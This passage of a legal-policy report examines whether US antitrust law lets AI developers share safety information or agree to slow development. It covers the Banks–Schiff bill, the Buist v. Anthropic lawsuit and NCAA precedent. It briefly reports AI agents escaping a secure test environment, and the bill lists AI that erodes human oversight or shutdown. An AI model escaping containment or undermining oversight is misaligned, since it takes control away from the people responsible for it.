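Supporters of a waiver often agree that a court would allow most joint safety work. They complain that a company has to decide long before any court does, and that its lawyers will often advise against joint work that is legal. They want Congress, or at least the agencies, to say in advance what AI developers may do together. The proposals differ a good deal on whether that should include slowing AI development.

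### How doubt can stop lawful cooperation

Suppose an engineer wants to work with a rival on detecting a new kind of attack, and the work would save her company $1 million. The company's lawyer sees a 5 percent chance of a lawsuit that costs $10 million to defend, and a 1 percent chance of losing $300 million in treble damages. The expected legal cost is $3.5 million, so the lawyer refuses, even though the company has a 99 percent chance of avoiding damages. With single damages, the expected cost would be $1.5 million, which is still more than the savings. The project might also protect millions of people who never bought the company's product, but the company does not count that benefit.

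The company may not even make the calculation. Schnabel and Crane argue that a slow legal review discourages busy researchers from asking for permission, especially at startups with few lawyers. They report that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for not cooperating more. Schnabel and Crane are advocates on this issue. They drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the bill they support.

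Their most concrete example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of someone else's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed that Chinese labs were doing this to their models on a large scale. Each company sees only its own traffic, so a lab that one company blocks can continue at another. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, behavior patterns and hashed prompts (scrambled copies they can match without reading the originals). Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation" about countering it.

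Meserole's testimony is better evidence than general complaints about uncertainty because he identified a specific conversation that did not happen. But he represents the companies, and distillation threatens their profits as well as national security.

Schnabel and Crane also want to protect some agreements to limit or delay releases. Anthropic first released its Mythos model, which was much better at hacking than earlier ones, only to trusted partners. A limited release delays distillation, but only until another company sells a comparable model to everyone. Several companies might therefore want to limit their first releases together, and a court could treat that as an output restriction. Government testing raises the same problem. A recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day review before a new frontier model comes out. If one company gave the government 90 days while its rivals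 gave 30, it would lose two months to them.

Schnabel and Crane think the existing forms of protection do not suit this work. Business review letters take months, and notification under the 1984 Act requires a written agreement, which researchers dealing with an urgent flaw will rarely have. They are right about the letters but overstate the problem with notification, because companies could sign one standing agreement, notify the government of it, and exchange warnings under it for years.

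The model for a new law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress passed in December 2015. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain threat information for cybersecurity purposes. Schnabel and Crane say that Congress acted because the agencies' April 2014 policy on sharing such information had left enough uncertainty to warrant a law. They concede that the act may not have moved the legal boundary much, but credit it with making the boundary clear.

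### What the companies have asked for

According to Huamani, Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Taken literally, such a waiver would let rival executives compare risks and discuss what a slowdown might involve, but it would not protect a promise to slow down. Amodei seems to have had more than conversations in mind, since Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that he wrote that coordinating on pace would need a waiver.

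The companies may have asked for more in private. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Only Congress could have granted an exemption that also bound subscribers and states.

Asking for a waiver also carries a legal risk. The four subscribers who sued in September built their complaint from public statements, which Stan notes include Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs can present the request as an admission that the plan is illegal without permission. That inference is weak because careful companies also ask permission for things that are probably legal. But the suit came within days of the essay, and it gives company lawyers a good reason to tell executives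 to keep quiet.

Some groups want the agencies to act first. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (a free-market think tank), RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks were among those that asked the Justice Department and the FTC for guidance on AI security work during the agencies' 2026 inquiry. The agencies could adopt a safe harbour without waiting for Congress, though Schnabel and Crane think guidance alone would not be enough.

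### Felstead's two proposals

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives Congress two options. The more ambitious is to amend the 1984 Act, which excludes agreements that restrict output, so that developers could restrict output if they demonstrated a link to reducing risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Congress could also confine the exception to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or a dangerous capability that emerges in testing.

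Suppose four developers adopt the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett designed, and one finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under Felstead's amendment, the four could stop work on comparable models for, say, 60 days, disclose the pause publicly, and submit to a review before extending it. The amendment would not let them pause just because they thought AI in general was moving too fast.

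If the amendment merely removed the exclusion, the four developers would get the Act's usual benefits, but they could still lose under the rule of reason, because a pause has few benefits to competition. If they lost after filing a notification, they would owe about a third as much in damages. To protect the pause itself, Congress would also have to tell courts to count the reduction in risk in the pause's favor, or declare qualifying pauses lawful.

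Felstead's other option is modeled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. That law might already cover some sharing of safety research, but Felstead thinks it would be prudent for Congress either to add AI to it expressly or to write a separate exemption for the risks of frontier models. Either change would protect companies more fully than the 1984 Act does, because an exempt exchange does not violate antitrust law at all. But it would cover less conduct than the 1984 Act, since the 2015 law concerns information and related help.

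One of Felstead's examples shows why information alone may not be enough. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, if that project shares its values and takes safety seriously. OpenAI would work out the terms case by case, which probably means reaching an agreement with the other developer. Felstead argues that such a deal might break section 1, because the two companies would be limiting output together. OpenAI has never used the clause, and its trigger is vague, so the conflict is largely theoretical.

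### The Banks–Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an exemption that covers both information and slowdowns. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) applies to six kinds of risk from AI:

- a hostile state, such as China or Russia, steals, distills or weaponizes it in a way that significantly threatens national security;
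- it substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- it disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security, public health or safety;
- it substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down;
- it improves itself, or helps to, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- it is open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or serves a hostile state.

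The bill protects two kinds of conduct. Companies may exchange information or "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff, to deal with one of these risks. They may also coordinate or make agreements to reduce a risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Before imposing a delay or limit, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

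The bill therefore covers pacing agreements. Developers could argue that Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity meets the fourth description, since he wants them to stop when they might no longer be able to monitor their models. A slowdown meant to give workers time to adjust would not qualify, because job losses are not on the list. A general notice that AI was advancing too fast would probably be too vague.

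The sponsors and Google, which supports the bill, drew little attention to the part that would let competitors agree to delay training. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, puts distillation in its headline. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Google praised the bill for helping companies share threat intelligence and work on standards and benchmarks.

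To qualify for the exemption, a company must use what it receives for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. If someone sues, the company has to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill lets only an insubstantial part of the conduct serve any other purpose.

A pause may have trouble meeting that test. Suppose three developers agree to hold back their next models for 90 days because of a biological risk. If one of them was already running late, it could lose the exemption over an email saying that the delay "buys us time to catch up". Even without such an email, each company joins partly because its rivals will be unable to overtake it. A judge might see that as an ordinary condition of a workable pause or as a commercial purpose, and the bill does not settle which. The companies would probably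 also have to disclose documents and testify about their purpose, so the exemption might not spare them the long litigation that its supporters complain about.

The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies fail to prove their purpose. The government can also win an injunction against a sincere agreement by showing that it is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The Attorney General could use this second ground if American developers paused and a Chinese lab seemed likely to reach the same dangerous capability first.

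Sen. Adam Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that stays illegal, but in the bill that list limits only the exchange of information and assistance. The clause on agreed delays has no such list, so plaintiffs would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test. A price agreement would surely fail that test, but a division of research areas, with each company leaving certain dangerous capabilities to another, is a harder case. The summary also says companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", whereas the bill requires notice only of a delay or limit.

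### The attempt to use the defense bill

The sponsors had first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version on June 15, and the table of contents reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists no section on AI and antitrust. Three days later, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had an amendment ready for the House bill, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment in the Senate. The Congressional Record (2026) for July 13 prints it with the note that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which means that senators had not yet debated it but could call it up later.

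Both amendments protect companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for delaying or limiting AI, while the later July 23 bill protects companies that "enter into agreements" to delay or limit it. A plaintiff could have argued that the amendments protected the discussions but not any agreement that resulted.

The amendments also gave enforcers more power. Under the Senate version, companies would lose their protection if the Attorney General determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Latta's version gave the FTC the same power and required notice to both agencies. Developers could have begun a pause under one Attorney General and lost their immunity under the next. In the July 23 bill, the sponsors replaced the Attorney General's determination with facts that must be proved in court.

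The exemption may have come closer to passing than these documents suggest. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. Congress was still arguing over the bill on November 12, when Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, described a dispute about an unrelated provision. There is no sign that an AI exemption had become law by early December.

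The separate bill had not visibly advanced either. The U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) has nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee on the day they introduced it. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Schiff would be in the majority, but President Trump's administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", and the bill would still need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

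### How the drafts compare with the 1984 Act

| Feature | The 1984 Act as amended | Defense-bill amendments | Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered activity | Joint research, testing, production and information exchange in any industry | Information and assistance on six kinds of AI risk | The same, plus agreements to delay or limit AI |
| Agreed delay | Excluded | Protects exchanges used to coordinate one | Protects the agreement |
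| Exchange of cost data | Allowed if the venture reasonably requires it | Not protected | Not protected |
| Notification | Optional; the government publishes a notice | Required before a delay; confidential | Required before a delay; confidential |
| Legal effect | Rule of reason | No violation | No violation |
| Damages if the companies lose | Single, if they notified | Treble | Treble |
| Expiry | None | None | None |

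Under the Banks–Schiff bill, companies that prove their purpose pay nothing, and those that fail to prove it face ordinary antitrust law, with treble damages. On a proven loss of $100 million, a company would therefore pay either nothing or $300 million. A company with a one-in-three chance of paying $300 million would have an expected bill of $100 million, the same as a notified venture that was certain to lose.

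For joint testing and warnings, developers could reduce that risk by notifying the government of a testing venture under the 1984 Act and also claiming the new exemption. If the exemption failed, their liability would still be limited to single damages. They might need the 1984 Act anyway, because the bill does not protect exchanges of cost information, and companies that pool computing power have to discuss what it costs. For a pause, they would have only the new exemption. Congress could fix this by limiting damages to the actual loss for companies that had given notice of a pause in good faith.

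Customers would also learn less than they can from the public notices under the 1984 Act. The Justice Department would have to keep a notice of a coordinated delay secret and could use it only to seek an injunction. The risk that the notice describes a flaw nobody has fixed justifies hiding the details. It does not justify hiding the companies' names or the existence of the delay, and Felstead's transparency condition would require disclosing at least those.

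The bill also sets no maximum length for a pause, whereas Felstead would allow only temporary ones. Developers could comply by notifying the department of a restriction that lasts until they consider the risk resolved. The exemption itself has no end date. The 1984 Act has none either, but it leaves antitrust law in force. When Congress granted a full exemption for cyber threat information in 2015, it set the law to expire in September 2025, so that lawmakers would have to decide whether to renew it.

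## The view that competitors should not set the pace of AI

Under the Banks–Schiff bill, competing AI developers could decide among themselves when to slow down and for how long, and the Attorney General would have to go to court to stop them. Critics on the left and the right think companies should not have that power. Some of these critics want AI to slow down, but they want elected governments to make that decision, because the leading developers could gain from a pause that protects their lead. In September 2026, four subscribers raised a related complaint in federal court in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

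### What the leading developers could gain from a slowdown

Competition forces developers to spend heavily just to keep the customers they have. If two developers each spend $5 billion on a new model and both models succeed, their market shares may hardly change, and most of the benefit goes to customers. If they agree to skip that generation instead, each keeps its customers and saves $5 billion without raising prices. They would have this commercial reason to slow down even if their fears about safety were sincere, and outsiders would struggle to tell which motive had determined the length of the pause.

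The effect on challengers depends on the kind of slowdown. If every developer stops training for a year, a company that was six months behind the leader will still be six months behind, and the leader will have sold the best model for a year without risk of losing first place. Under a common limit like the one Pachocki proposed, the challenger can keep going until it catches up with the leader at the limit, but it can't overtake. Anthropic warned in its June essay, which Lawfare quotes, that a slowdown could increase the danger if it allowed less careful developers to close the gap. A leader that believes this has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to prefer a slowdown that preserves its lead.

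A private agreement is a poor way to shut out rivals because it binds only the companies that sign it, and the others could keep training and overtake them. To hold challengers back, the leaders would need the government to impose limits or expensive safety requirements on the whole industry. An audit program that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales and 10 percent from one with $200 million.

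Critics therefore look at what the companies want from lawmakers as well as what they say to one another. On September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for international technical standards for frontier AI, led by the United States. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that critics thought both companies were partly trying to entrench themselves against smaller rivals. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner made the same charge about Anthropic's policy work and quoted David Sacks, as White House AI czar, accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

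The critics have shown that the leading AI companies have an incentive to shut out rivals, but not that they are acting on it. Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to its work without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and it is hard to see how that shuts anyone out. But the case against private pacing does not depend on bad faith. Slowing down delays any benefits of the next models, while racing ahead exposes people to danger. Somebody has to weigh one against the other, and most of the people affected have no say in who runs an AI company.

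Rivals can also use a joint safety effort to do less about safety, as the government alleged in its case over the carmakers' pollution research. AI developers that agreed on a common standard might be tempted to do the same, since none of them would lose customers to a safer rival.

### The officials who oppose an exemption

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a Senate hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would give "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" an antitrust exemption to collaborate, Huamani reports. He argued that they could collude and stifle competition. His objection would apply to narrow waivers as well as broad ones, because he does not trust the companies that would receive them.

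According to Law360, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson distrusts companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Companies may make both requests because they expect Congress to take years and might want permission to act in the meantime. The requests are also consistent with the entrenchment argument, in which leading companies need an agreement to restrain one another and regulation to restrain everyone else.

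Law360 also reports that the Trump administration dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging". In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors away from a profitable company. Huamani reports that President Trump, by contrast, called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders would want regulation that, if strong, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". These arguments can't both be right about the same rule, because a rule only works as a moat if the leaders can afford to comply and their challengers can't.

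The administration's position makes more sense as a preference for rivalry. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said in March that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" whose models kept leapfrogging each other. He was arguing against antitrust intervention in AI, but a pacing agreement among those labs would end the leapfrogging he praised.

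Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was less firm. He told an audience in April that he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He added that his division still had to crack down on unlawful collaborations and was monitoring how AI companies shared information.

### Hanley and Rao's plan

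Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, agree with lawyers such as Abbott that AI companies can coordinate on safety without an exemption. This is partly why they find the request for one suspicious. Their article in the *Washington Monthly* offers a way to organize safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". The Open Markets Institute describes the plan as a broadly representative standards body, supervised by the government, that would set clear safeguards for frontier AI and preserve competition.

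The main change from Amodei's proposal is who takes part. If four chief executives agree on a safety threshold that suits all of them, none has a reason to object, but smaller developers and customers would have one. Broad membership is not enough on its own. In the plastic conduit case, the steel companies won their vote by packing an open meeting. A government supervisor could refuse to accept a vote like that.

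The plan depends awkwardly on the government it is meant to replace. It assumes little leadership from Washington for now, but its standards body needs a federal supervisor with the will and the technical staff to overrule OpenAI or Google. Supervision also does not by itself make an agreement lawful, and the 2004 amendments protect a standards body from treble damages but not the companies on its committees. The body could safely publish tests and safeguards, but if it voted to cap the capability of everyone's models, its members would face the same legal trouble as the four executives.

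### Binding rules in place of private agreement

Other critics want a law. Wheeler and Levin (2024) objected in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* that voluntary commitments lack enforcement. They proposed a supervised process in which companies and civil society develop standards together and revise them as the technology changes, much as the mobile phone industry moved from 1G to 5G. They also wanted the market to reward companies that exceed the standard. A private agreement on a common level of safety could discourage companies from doing so.

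The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared about a week after the employees' statement in July 2026, defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. It tentatively proposes American regulation to do this. Companies that obey such a rule have not agreed with one another, so section 1 is not a problem, and the rule also binds developers that would never have signed a private pact. But the rule still needs a measure of capability that companies can't game, and Congress could write it in a way that favors the leading developers.

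Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, believes that the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous or defective AI products under existing law. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp doubts this in The Monopoly Problem's *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* (2026). Such enforcement comes after the harm, and he argues that if it worked well enough, it would be hard to explain why so many organizations write safety standards in advance for buildings and electrical goods. His argument is even stronger for harms that nobody could compensate afterwards.

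The states might act if Congress does not, and an article in ProMarket argues that they can facilitate a slowdown without the federal government. The Supreme Court's decision in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) suggests one way. California had organized its raisin growers to hold back part of their crop to keep prices up, and the Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a program that the state itself had imposed. Later cases require the state to clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise it, so a governor's approval of a deal the companies had already made would not be enough.

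All of these proposals face the practical problem of what to do until a government acts. Amanda Askell and colleagues, in a paper that Lawfare discusses, described safety among competing developers as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting. Banning competitors from jointly setting the pace leaves that problem in place, because a company could still stop on its own but would fall behind. Critics who want government to decide therefore have to accept either a continued race or something like Hanley and Rao's interim body while they wait.

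### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly.

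The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan. It has no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. Every fact in it comes from a press report or a public statement by a named executive. The plaintiffs use these events:

- **July 28.** Senior employees of several developers sign a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.
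- **September 12.** Amodei publishes his essay, which the complaint treats as an offer. Altman, Musk and Hassabis reply favorably the same day, which it treats as acceptance.
- **September 14.** Altman says OpenAI will not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.
- **September 15.** Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirms that the company has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

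The plaintiffs also argue that the companies showed they understood the plan as coordination when they asked whether it was lawful, and showed intent when they then went ahead. Whether going ahead shows intent depends on what OpenAI went ahead with. Altman's remark was about giving the public confidence in OpenAI's safety work, much of which OpenAI can do alone.

The plaintiffs claim that their subscriptions are less valuable, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They argue that subscribers pay the same each month for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. They are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

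The plaintiffs oppose the "shortcut" of the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that any of the companies may slow down by its own decision, and they do not object if the companies ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety.

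The four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment. The court does not appear to have ruled on the case by early December 2026.

### Whether the companies agreed to anything

The companies' most obvious defence is that they discussed a problem in public and promised one another nothing. They would rely on *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which subscribers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The subscribers pointed out that the companies had behaved alike, and quoted one chief executive's public remark that invading a neighbour's territory would not be right. The Supreme Court held that the case should be dismissed because a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest an actual agreement, and companies can behave alike for their own separate reasons.

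The plaintiffs could answer with *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight recipients and asked them to restrict cheaper cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it, but the Court still found an agreement, because each knew that the others had received the same invitation and each had gone along with it. An essay that asks an industry to coordinate, and that rival chief executives endorse within hours, looks much like that letter.

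The distributors imposed the restrictions, but nobody has yet shown that Google or SpaceXAI delayed a model because of Amodei's essay, and the executives' replies did not say how much slower anyone would go. Lehane's remark is the plaintiffs' most useful fact because it shows private contact over several weeks. But the companies could have spent those weeks discussing testing methods or incident reports, which existing law mostly allows. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI, so the case against it looks weakest.

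The judge's decision on this point matters more than usual because the filing contains no evidence from inside the companies. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand emails, minutes and release schedules; otherwise, the public may never learn what the companies discussed.

### Whether subscribers have lost anything

The companies can also argue that subscribers have lost nothing. Nobody's price went up on September 12, and six days is too short for a slowdown to show in any product. To win damages, the plaintiffs would have to prove how good the models would have been without the agreement and what the difference was worth.

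Suppose subscribers proved that the agreement had delayed a better model by three months, and that the improvement was worth $4 a month to the average subscriber. The average loss would be $12. For a class of 10 million people, the total would be $120 million, or $360 million after trebling. But the three-month delay would be very hard to prove, because progress sped up sharply in 2026 and so provides no steady baseline. Economists who used the pace before that change would reach a very different estimate from those who used the pace after it.

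The defence is much weaker against the injunction. The Clayton Act lets a private party ask a court to prevent a threatened loss, so the plaintiffs would not have to wait for a slower product. They would still need to prove that an agreement existed or was imminent. An injunction could forbid the companies to coordinate on pace while leaving each free to slow down alone. The week after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was doing this, pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

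### Whether asking for rules is protected

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, companies may lobby the government together, even for measures that would hurt their rivals. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign to win laws that would hamper truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, partly because lawmakers need to hear what people want, and partly because a ban might have violated the constitutional right to petition. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court also protected lobbying by large coal companies and the miners' union, which had pressed the Labor Secretary for a minimum wage that small mines would struggle to pay.

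Antitrust law would ordinarily not stop the leading AI developers from entrenching themselves by lobbying together for a licensing law that only they could afford to comply with. *Pennington* protects such lobbying whatever its motive. There is an exception for "sham" petitions, in which companies use the process itself to harass a rival and do not care about the result. But a sincere attempt to obtain a self-serving law is not a sham, so opponents would have to defeat the law in Congress.

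In *Buist*, the doctrine protects the July statement, which asked the US government to support an international effort, and Amodei's request for a waiver. This is of limited help to the companies, because the plaintiffs say they are suing over coordination that allegedly happened without permission and do not object to requests of this kind. Under *Pennington*, a judge may also admit lobbying as evidence of the purpose behind other conduct, so a jury might still hear about the waiver request.

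The doctrine doesn't protect companies that restrain trade themselves. In the plastic conduit case, the steel companies claimed its protection, arguing that many local governments adopted the association's code as law. The Supreme Court refused because a private association had made the decision and some of its members stood to profit from it. An AI standards body could expect the same result if it argued that Congress was likely to adopt its limits later.

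*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is the case closest to a pause meant to pressure the government into acting. Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants at the city's expense stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that they had been petitioning the government. The Supreme Court held that they could ask for higher fees together but could not stage a boycott to get them. AI developers that jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law would face the same objection.

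## Whether an agreement to slow down could be lawful

AI developers that agreed to slow down would probably lose an antitrust case under current American law. A judge might find the agreement illegal under the per se rule without considering their reasons for it. Under the rule of reason they could defend the agreement, but judges weigh only effects on competition, so the aim of preventing a disaster would not count in its favor. The outcome is harder to predict for narrower agreements, such as one to hold back any model that fails a safety test.

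### Targets to beat and limits to keep

If a chipmaker in the 1990s had reached the roadmap's 0.18-micron generation a year before the published date, its rivals would have lost some sales, but the roadmap would still have been useful to suppliers and everyone else.

If four AI developers agree not to train beyond a certain level and one of them does, it gains a lead, and the other three have a strong reason to abandon the limit too. A single company going faster may therefore end a pacing agreement, while a roadmap can remain in use however many companies move ahead of it.

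The developers would therefore need binding promises, inspections and some penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vaguer understanding would be easier for the developers to defend in court, but they would have less reason to trust it.

The expected effect on supply differs as well. A roadmap should bring better chips sooner, while developers would sign a pacing agreement to delay powerful models. A judge would not need expert economic evidence to see this difference.

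### Output limits and college football

One of the main Supreme Court precedents on output limits, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), concerns televised college football. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia challenged a plan by the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sports. The plan limited the total number of televised games, allowed each team to appear at most six times in two years, and barred colleges from selling their games outside it. When a group of football colleges signed a more generous contract with NBC, the NCAA threatened to discipline any college that took part. The trial court found that stations would have shown many more games without the plan, and that the networks paid high fees because the NCAA kept games scarce.

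The Supreme Court said that agreements between rivals to limit price or output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are likely to harm competition. It applied the rule of reason anyway, since a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things, such as the rules of the game. The NCAA still lost, seven to two. The Court made it justify the limits without first requiring the universities to prove that it had market power. Quoting the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, the Court noted that judges can sometimes apply the rule of reason "in the twinkling of an eye", which lawyers call a quick look.

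Being judged under the rule of reason might therefore change very little for AI developers. If a judge saw their pause as a plain limit on output, they would have to show almost at once that it benefits competition. The Court also said that good motives do not save an agreement that harms competition.

Developers would also struggle to get the exception that the NCAA got. Football needs agreed rules before anyone can play, whereas companies already sell AI models without agreeing to pause. Felstead suggests that courts may instead decline to apply the per se rule because the type of arrangement is unfamiliar, citing *Board of Regents*. The case gives only limited support, because the Court said that its decision did not rest on courts' lack of experience with the type of arrangement. It added in a footnote that limits on price and output are usually suspect enough to condemn without studying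 the industry.

The Court contrasted the football plan with the license in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), which it had treated more leniently. Under that license, composers sold the rights to their music as a single package, but each could still sell separately and nobody capped total sales. The chip roadmap resembles the composers' license on both points, since each company stayed free to go its own way and nobody limited the industry's output. A pacing agreement resembles the football plan, which restricted separate sales and capped the total.

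The football limits began as a pause in 1951, when the NCAA declared a moratorium on televised games while researchers studied whether television was hurting ticket sales. The University of Pennsylvania said it would televise its home games anyway. The NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, four opponents refused to play there, and Pennsylvania gave in. The NCAA was still limiting televised games three decades later. The Court did not rule on the moratorium, but this history gives a judge some reason to doubt that a limit will be temporary just because the parties to it expect it to be.

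### Four clauses of an agreement

Suppose four leading developers sign a contract with four clauses:

- They will share the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities.
- They will all run the same test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.
- None of them will release a model that fails it.
- For six months, none of them will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs during training.

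The U.S. Code treats these clauses very differently:

| Clause | Does the Act's definition cover it? | Does an exclusion remove it? | Likely approach in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share test results | Yes, as an exchange of research information | Only for commercial data that the venture does not need | Rule of reason, which the Act requires |
| Use a common test | Yes, as experimentation | Only if it limits members' other research | Rule of reason, which the Act requires |
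| Do not release a model that fails | No | Yes, as a limit on providing a product | Per se rule or quick look; fuller review if tied to an open standard |
| Do not train above a set size | No | Yes, as a limit on other research | Per se rule or quick look |

Companies that share test results would need to be careful about what else they reveal. Rivals could use a biology test score to judge how strong an unreleased model is, and a note that engineers will fix the problem by May to estimate its launch date. Rivals need to know that a model can help with a pathogen, and how, but probably not when it will go on sale, so the Act would not protect an exchange of launch dates.

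**Using a common test.** The Act's provision on product testing covers only things the venture itself makes, so the developers should rely on the provisions for experiments and the systematic study of observable facts. The clause becomes risky if it bars the companies from running other safety tests, because that would restrict each company's own research and stop them from competing to be the most careful.

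Companies that agree to hold back any model that fails their venture's test might argue that the ban is reasonably necessary to the venture, because a test without consequences is pointless. The Act does not allow that argument for a limit on providing a product.

Ordinary antitrust law would then apply. A plaintiff would call the ban a naked limit on output, and the companies would call it ancillary to their testing. The companies' argument is weak, because they can run the test and share the results without making promises to one another about release.

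AI developers would do better to have an open standards body publish a release threshold and let each company decide whether to follow it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects standards bodies, and it has no exclusion for a standard that advises holding a product back. The body might therefore be judged under the rule of reason and be liable for single rather than triple damages. The companies would still need evidence that each decided independently.

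Felstead suggests that the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme might count as a standards body. That seems doubtful, because the Act protects voluntary standards and the auditor's orders would bind every company that signed. Felstead also thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests could give the companies a plausible case for the rule of reason. But separate contracts with one auditor would not defeat the claim that the companies had agreed with each other. Each would sign because the others were signing, much as the film distributors did in *Interstate Circuit*.

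**Capping the size of training runs.** The Act permits limits on a member's other research only to protect confidential information, and a cap would not serve that purpose. If a court treated training as production, the exclusion for outside production would apply instead. The companies could try to avoid both rules by moving all their largest training runs into one joint laboratory, since the laboratory's own timetable would not be "other" research. But they would still have to promise not to train large models elsewhere, and the Act would not protect that promise.

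The developers' best technical argument would be that customers buy answers, and training is only an input. A company that is not using its chips for training can use them to serve more customers, so a six-month cap on training might even lower prices for a while. This argument has some merit and might persuade a judge not to apply the per se rule. But a customer who would otherwise have had a better model in the fourth month loses something that the companies compete to provide. The congressional report on the 1984 Act treated slower innovation as a harm in its own right.

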